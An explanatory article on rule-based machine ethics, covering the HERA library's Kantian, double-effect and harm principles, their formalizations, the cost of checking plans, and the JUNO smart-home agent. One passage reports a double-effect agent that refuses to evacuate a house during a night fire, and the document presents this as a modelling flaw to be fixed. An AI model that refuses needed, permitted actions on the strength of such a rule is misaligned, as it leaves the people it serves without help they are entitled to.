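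Kant would agree that Bob isn't using her. Kleingeld points out that Kant explicitly denies that an egoist who refuses to help uses the person in need merely as a means. But Kant still thought the refusal wrong, because treating people as ends includes furthering their ends. HERA's rule requires an action to treat someone as an end only if the action also treats them as a means. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* makes a similar objection to Kleingeld's interpretation, arguing that if both halves of Kant's formula apply only to people we use, the formula yields no positive duties to anyone else.

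Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a *meritorious principle*, which requires choosing, from the actions that the rule permits, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits one person and refraining benefits no one, so Bob must rescue her. If several actions tie, he may choose any of them. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible further condition, to prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances, which would also require Bob to rescue Alice.

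The meritorious principle considers how many people benefit but not how much each gains, so giving biscuits to two people would take priority over saving one from drowning. It is also stricter than Kant's own view, because it applies to every choice, whereas Kant classed helping others as a *wide* duty, one that leaves room to decide when and how much to help. In the trolley case under Reading 1, the principle would require the bystander to pull the lever, since doing so aims to benefit five people.

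Lindner and Bentzen leave one of Kant's examples unsolved. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. He uses nobody, and both goals benefit only him, so neither principle distinguishes between them. Adding an audience that would enjoy his art would give the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant considered developing one's talents a duty to oneself.

They also disclaim any attempt "to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant", claiming instead that their version of his ideas can be useful in machine ethics. This is a fair reply to complaints that Kant would have drawn some line elsewhere. It doesn't resolve the problem that the fraud is permitted once someone rewrites the goals, which would be a defect in a robot whatever Kant thought.

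### Formalizing the universal-law formula instead

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) quotes that disclaimer and aims instead to be as faithful to the philosophical literature as possible. Singh formalizes Kant's first formulation, which permits acting only on maxims that one could will as universal laws. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The system prohibits a maxim if acting on it would no longer achieve the goal once everyone did so. The false promise fails this test because lenders would stop lending if everyone short of cash made such promises.

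Singh added this rule to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, using about 100 lines of code. The system can distinguish lies from jokes using the assumption that nobody will believe a given falsehood if everyone utters it. A lie then fails because its goal requires belief, but a joke can still amuse people who don't believe it. The system passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two. However, Singh used those same tests while developing the system, and did not run HERA on them.

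This approach has a problem similar to the one with goals. A maxim to lie for easy money if one's name is John Doe passes the test, because a few lying John Does would not destroy trust. Singh acknowledges this *tailoring objection* and leaves it to future work to determine which circumstances are morally relevant.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, criticizes HERA's version directly, saying that it rests moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The criticism is largely right: nothing in the logic says when a person counts as affected, and the suicide case turns on that. Olson's alternative is another universal-law logic, in which a program looks for a contradiction between an agent's maxim and a world where everyone follows it. It handles refusing to help without a second principle:

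1. The agent's maxim is never to help others, so as to have time for leisure.
2. Everyone wants leisure, so in the imagined world nobody helps anybody.
3. Nobody can stay alive without some help from others.
4. The agent therefore wills a world in which the agent is dead, but willing anything requires being alive.

The conclusion is that one must help someone at some point. This is closer to Kant's wide duty than the meritorious principle is, but it does not settle whether Bob must save Alice today. Formally, the duty is to help others *in order to have leisure*, because Olson's definition of obligation keeps the maxim's original purpose. Olson concedes that a murder might still pass if it is described as "destroying a collection of cells", so human moral judgment may still be needed to describe the act properly.

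### The library at work

Lindner and Bentzen demonstrate the code with the suicide case. The modeller writes the situation as a JSON file, a plain-text format of named fields:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `actions` | `["suicide"]` | the one available action |
| `background` | `[]` | no background facts |
| `consequences` | `["dead"]` | the one consequence |
| `patients` | `["Bob"]` | the only person considered |
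| `mechanisms` | `{"dead": "suicide"}` | the structural equation |
| `affects` | `{"suicide": [["Bob", "+"]], "dead": []}` | the act affects Bob, his death affects nobody |
| `goals` | `{"suicide": ["dead"]}` | the act aims at death |

A Python program imports the model class as `cm` and the Kantian principle as `ci`, along with the predicates `Means` and `End`. It then loads the file, sets the action to true and asks three questions:

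| Call | Output | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `m = cm("suicide.json", {"suicide": True})` | – | load the model, with Bob choosing suicide |
| `m.models(Means("Reading-1", "Bob"))` | `True` | Bob treats himself as a means |
| `m.models(End("Bob"))` | `False` | he does not treat himself as an end |
| `m.evaluate(ci)` | `False` | the rule forbids the act |

The Kantian rule joined HERA's growing set of ethical principles. *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, a 2024 set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, lists seven: utilitarianism, double effect, do no harm, do no instrumental harm (harm used as a means), action-focused deontology, intention-focused deontology, and patient-focused deontology, which is the Kantian rule. The slides do not list the Pareto principle from 2017.

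The library exists in Python, as a package called `ethics`, and in the logic programming language Prolog. The *ethics* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, lists about 120 releases, from version 0.5.1 on 3 April 2017 to 0.22.3 on 4 October 2019. In late November 2026, 0.22.3 was still the current release on PyPI, the standard public repository for Python packages, and its page there, *ethics 0.22.3*, had no project description. The developers moved the maintained code to GitHub. In 2024, GitHub listed the Prolog version as last updated on 2 January 2021.

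A University of Freiburg lab course in summer 2019 directed students to HERA and to Furhat, a conversational robot. A session in a University of Edinburgh postgraduate course demonstrated the flowers case, then asked students to program the suicide and false-promise cases. It came with tutorials on both kinds of model, on moral planning and on explanations. The university's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2025) page still listed the course for 2025/26.

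## Judging whole plans and running a smart home

Every case so far has involved a single choice. A household robot has to carry out many actions in sequence, and judging them one at a time can rule out a good plan or allow a harmful one. Suppose a care robot must wake a patient to give her medicine. Waking her makes things slightly worse at first, so a utilitarian check of that action alone forbids it, and she never gets the medicine. Pushing a crate onto a railway track hurts nobody until a train comes, so a check of the push alone can allow it.

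*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) applies HERA's principles to whole sequences of actions. A journal version followed in 2020.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The plan models include time. A state of the world is a list of facts, such as the trolley's position. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it. Outside events, such as the trolley's advance, happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. As before, the modeller assigns utilities to actions and facts.

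Two principles carry over easily to whole plans. The deontological principle permits a plan if no action in it has negative utility. The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable final state has a higher total utility. Because the utilitarian principle considers only the final state, a plan that hurts someone for an hour and then heals them scores as if the harm had never happened, unless the modeller adds a fact such as "has been in pain" that stays true permanently.

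Principles about causing harm need a but-for test that works on plans. Lindner and colleagues simulate the plan again after deleting either a whole action or just one of its effects. If a deletion makes a later action impossible, the simulation skips that action and continues.

In an earlier workshop paper, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) explain why a simpler test fails. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had sketched a rule for plans in which one effect is a means to another if some action requires the first and a later action produces the second. The rule gives the wrong result when a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he want tea, and Alice gets hers later, so the rule counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's tea. The deletion test avoids this mistake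 because Alice would still have got her tea if the announcement had not made Bob want any.

The test also has to try deleting every combination of effects, because deleting them only one at a time or all at once can miss a difference. If a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the object stays visible when one source fails, and only deleting both makes a difference. But pressing a toggle switch twice leaves a lamp in the same state as not pressing it at all, so the presses seem to matter only if exactly one of them is deleted.

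The new test partly fixes the but-for test's problem with backup causes. It detects those inside the plan, such as the candle, but still misses those outside it, such as the sinking of the boat.

### Three principles about harm

The *do-no-harm principle* permits a plan only if every bad fact in its final state would still hold no matter which of the plan's actions the agent skipped. Doing nothing always passes. A plan that cures a sick patient and then reinfects her fails because skipping only the second step would have left her healthy, even though she ends up no worse than she began. The principle does permit making a healthy patient sick and then curing her, since she is healthy in the final state.

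The *Asimovian principle* is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which prohibits a robot from injuring a human or allowing harm through inaction. It forbids a plan if *any* alternative plan would have avoided one of the harms in its final state. In both trolley cases it forbids every plan, because somebody dies whatever the agent does and each death was avoidable. A robot that followed only this principle would therefore get no guidance in such dilemmas.

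The *do-no-instrumental-harm principle* allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to one of the plan's goals. A bad fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would make a goal fail. Lindner and colleagues construct a case where this rule is stricter than do-no-harm, although it looks looser. In their case, the harm will happen even if the agent skips the action, so do-no-harm permits acting. But if the agent acts, the goal depends on the harm happening early, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids it.

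The principle of double effect uses this rule as its fourth condition. The other conditions carry over except the fifth, with the plan's goals replacing the agent's intentions. In HERA's original version, the fifth condition counted only what the action caused, but the total now includes every fact in the final state, whoever is responsible for it. If the modeller added ten unavoidable deaths in another town to the classical trolley case, the total would fall from 4 to −6, and double effect would forbid the bystander from saving the five.

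### The footbridge and the problem of closeness

In the plan model of the footbridge case, a single variable describes the big man. Its value is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track", and pushing him changes it from the first to the second. One time step later, the trolley kills the five people if he is still on the bridge. The goal is for the five to live, and pushing has a utility of −1.

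If the program keeps the push but deletes its effect, "dead on the track", the man is still on the bridge and the five die. His death is therefore a means of saving them, as in HERA's single-action model. The principle of double effect forbids the push both because the act is bad in itself and because it uses a bad means.

The second reason depends on treating "dead" and "on the track" as one fact. Suppose a modeller uses separate variables for the man's location and whether he is alive, and gives the −1 to his death and nothing to his location. Deleting only his death leaves him alive on the track, where his body still stops the trolley and saves the five, so his death is no longer a means. Double effect still forbids the push, but only because someone gave pushing a negative number. If that number were zero, the principle would permit the push.

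| Principle | Pull the lever | Push, one fact | Push, two facts | Push, two facts, act neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
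| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

Using two variables is arguably better modelling. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), which presents another logic-based system for tracing causes, recommends that the actions in the trolley problem directly affect the trolley's movement, not people's lives. If the footbridge case were modelled the same way, the push would move the man and the collision would kill him, which separates the two facts.

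Philosophers have faced this problem for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the problem of closeness as the difficulty of distinguishing harms that are only side effects of the agent's means from harms so close to the means that the agent must intend them too. According to Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, the usual worry is that what seemed to be an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. This description fits the two-variable model exactly.

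*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. Explorers are trapped behind him as flood water rises, and they have dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death, but she admitted that it is hard to say how closely two effects must be connected before intending one counts as intending the other.

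Warren Quinn tried to do without closeness by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and contributes to their harm. Pushing the man fits this description however many variables the model has. Fischer and colleagues object that a trivial lie can fit it too. In their example, Jack lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse to get him out of the library, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. This objection has less force for a planning program, since it can foresee any harm in its model. But to use Quinn's test, the plan models would have to represent persons, as HERA's Kantian models do.

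Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main definition of a means removes the *entities* involved in the harm instead of the harmful fact. Without the big man, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means even if the model has two variables. But the test seems to fail in Foot's cave. If the fat man did not exist, the explorers could walk out, so his death would count as a side effect of blasting him. The definition is also too strict in other cases. If a robot calls a surgeon out in the rain to save a patient, removing the surgeon leaves the patient untreated, so the surgeon's getting wet counts as a means to the cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of the closeness problem, so it would be unfair to expect one from a software library. But a user of HERA has to choose the variables,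 and that choice can settle, without anyone noticing, whether a harm counts as a means.

### What it costs to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues also proved how hard it is to check a finished plan under each principle. The difficulty depends on how many alternatives the check has to consider.

The deontological principle considers none. A program reads the utility of each action once, so its running time is proportional to the length of the plan. This is well within *polynomial time*, the usual standard for a manageable problem.

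To apply do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect, a program compares the plan with versions that have some actions deleted. The plan fails if even one of these versions avoids the harm or misses the goal, and checking a single version is quick. To show that the plan passes, the program may have to rule out every combination of deletions, and each additional action can double the number of combinations. These problems are *co-NP-complete*, which means that no known method solves all cases quickly. The proof for do-no-harm turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan. Each true-or-false variable becomes an action that the agent can keep or skip, and the harm is avoidable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

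The utilitarian and Asimovian principles require comparing the plan with every other plan the agent could have followed, including plans that share no actions with it and may be extremely long. Checking them is *PSPACE-complete*: a program can do it with a reasonable amount of memory but may need an impractically long time. The utilitarian check is as hard as planning itself, because any planning problem can be turned into one by awarding one point for a trivial task and another for solving the problem. The plan that does only the trivial task is then permissible only if the original problem has no solution. Double effect has more conditions than utilitarianism but is easier to check, because it doesn't require determining whether a better plan exists.

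These are worst cases, but checking can be slow even in fairly small examples. Benninger (2018) adapted Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates, for *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, adding a cat that the player could kill and a train that could hit a crate. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a 5-step solution that killed the cat, while the harmless solution took 22 steps. A 22-step plan has 4,194,304 versions with different actions left out. Three of Benninger's five methods found the harmless plan in under a second, because a plan that ends without any harm needs no further checking. The other two reached the one-hour limit. Benninger then added a train crash that nothing could prevent. One more method timed out, and the remaining two took 12 to 15 minutes, because they had to go through the partial plans to establish that the player had not caused the crash.

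Benninger also found that the wording of an action could make the check give wrong results. If the action is "move right from square 1 to square 2", skipping an earlier move leaves the player on the wrong square and makes all the later moves impossible. The simulation then misses harmless alternatives, so the check may approve a harmful plan. Writing the action as "move right" solved this but made the planning software far slower to start.

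Researchers disagree about how much these computing demands matter. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists the combinations of possible actions among several reasons why "perfect moral machines are impossible". *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves similar hardness results for its own causal definition of harm, but says symmetries should make real problems much easier than the worst case. Benninger's puzzles give some support to both views, since 22-step cases took either a fraction of a second or many minutes, depending on whether an accident had happened.

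### A smart home whose values change with context

The plan models use a fixed set of utilities, but in a home the value of things changes during the day. For example, people want to be able to see in the evening but not while they are asleep. JUNO, the agent that Dennis and colleagues built around HERA in 2021, accounts for this by changing the model before each decision. It can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house.

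JUNO repeats a cycle:

1. It takes in information from its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It works out which contexts apply, such as night or fire.
3. It starts from a default model and makes the changes that each of those contexts calls for.
4. It builds a HERA model and asks which actions are permissible.
5. It selects one, carries it out and starts again.

In Dennis and colleagues' example, the default model assigns a utility of 50 to safety, 10 to being able to see and −1 to using electricity. The night context lowers the utility of seeing to 0 and assigns −1 to being awake. A context can also add goals, background facts and effects on people. Two contexts that can hold at once must not assign different values to the same thing, so the order of the changes doesn't matter. This rule keeps the system simple, but someone must resolve conflicts between contexts, such as night and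 a fire, in advance.

JUNO also determines intentions differently. HERA's Kantian models need a list of goals for each action, which Dennis and colleagues found hard for users to write. Users of JUNO instead list goals for the whole system, and the software assigns each action the listed goals it causes. A programmer can therefore no longer give a goal to one action and withhold it from another that also achieves it. The agent also counts as aiming at every listed goal it happens to bring about.

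The utilitarian and Kantian agents differ on whether to turn on the games console. Turning it on would keep the noisy children quiet so that a parent can either watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The utilitarian agent turns it on in both cases, but the Kantian agent does so only for the wrapping. Both plans use the children to get quiet, but only the wrapping has a goal that benefits them, because the presents are for them. The Kantian agent refuses to help the television viewer even in the evening, when the children are allowed to play and enjoy it, because their enjoyment is not one of the system's goals, just as Alice's was not one of Bob's when he gave her flowers.

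On a quiet evening, the Kantian rule permits every action without ranking them, so the agent would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian principle to choose among the permitted actions, and on an ordinary day that principle determines most of what the Kantian agent does.

Dennis and colleagues then verified a safety property by exploring every combination of contexts and every sequence in which contexts could change, whereas HERA's own model checker evaluates one situation. They proved that whenever either agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate. The proof does not cover a broken smoke detector, because it applies only once the agent believes there is a fire. It also does not show that the attempt happens by any deadline or that anyone gets out. The result assumes that the contexts and causal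 rules in the model describe the house correctly.

### The house that would not evacuate

The 2021 paper left out a third agent, which used the principle of double effect. This agent would not evacuate the house during a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that the team could not agree on how to fix the agent.

A simplified version of its model has this causal chain:

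- turning on the lights makes the lights be on (utility −1, for the electricity);
- if the lights are on, people can see;
- if people can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave;
- if they leave, they are safe (utility +10).

The sensible option is to turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of 9. But nobody could see to leave if the lights were not on, so the lights being on, a bad consequence, is a but-for cause of people leaving, a good one. This violates the fourth condition, so double effect forbids the evacuation. Evacuating in the dark achieves nothing, so it fails as well. JUNO is designed to do nothing when HERA permits no action, and this default does not need HERA's approval.

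In the simplified model as printed, the second and third conditions also fail. Turning on the lights has a bad intended consequence, which is that the lights are on. The evacuation is intended to make people leave, but leaving has no utility of its own. Only safety has that, and it is missing from the list of intentions.

Dennis and Fisher lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the wasted electricity would be a side effect of the rescue. (The printed model would also need safety among its intentions.) The same distinction separated the big man's death from his presence on the track. It gives a sensible verdict about the lights but a disturbing one about the man, and nothing in the formalism distinguishes the two cases.

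A better repair might be to apply HERA's fourth condition only to harms above a threshold of seriousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, double effect concerns grave harms such as killing, and it is a misinterpretation to think that causing harm as a means is always wrong. Surgeons, for example, amputate limbs to save lives, and dentists probe for pain. HERA's condition applies to anything with a negative utility, so it treats a unit of electricity like a human life. A threshold would let the house turn on its lights. Setting one would require choosing utilities more carefully than in the examples so far, since the single death in the trolley model also has a utility of −1.

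This model looked like common sense, and its own developers missed the problem. For Dennis and Fisher, this weakens a common argument for explicit ethical models, that the people affected can inspect and approve them. They therefore want developers to verify two kinds of property. One is that the program follows its ethical theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the least bad option by that theory's standards. The other is that the theory and values give the right answer in specific scenarios. In earlier work with an uncrewed aircraft, for example, they checked that it would make an emergency landing on an empty road only if no empty field was available.

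The double-effect house needs the second kind of check, since it applied its principle correctly. The check must also cover every context, because the obstacle disappears by day, when people can see without the lights. For systems that learn their users' values, Dennis and Fisher suggest repeating such checks as the values change and flagging any conflict with standard ethics. A fire scenario is easy to write because everyone agrees on the answer, but they acknowledge that dilemmas like the trolley problem often have no agreed answer to check against.
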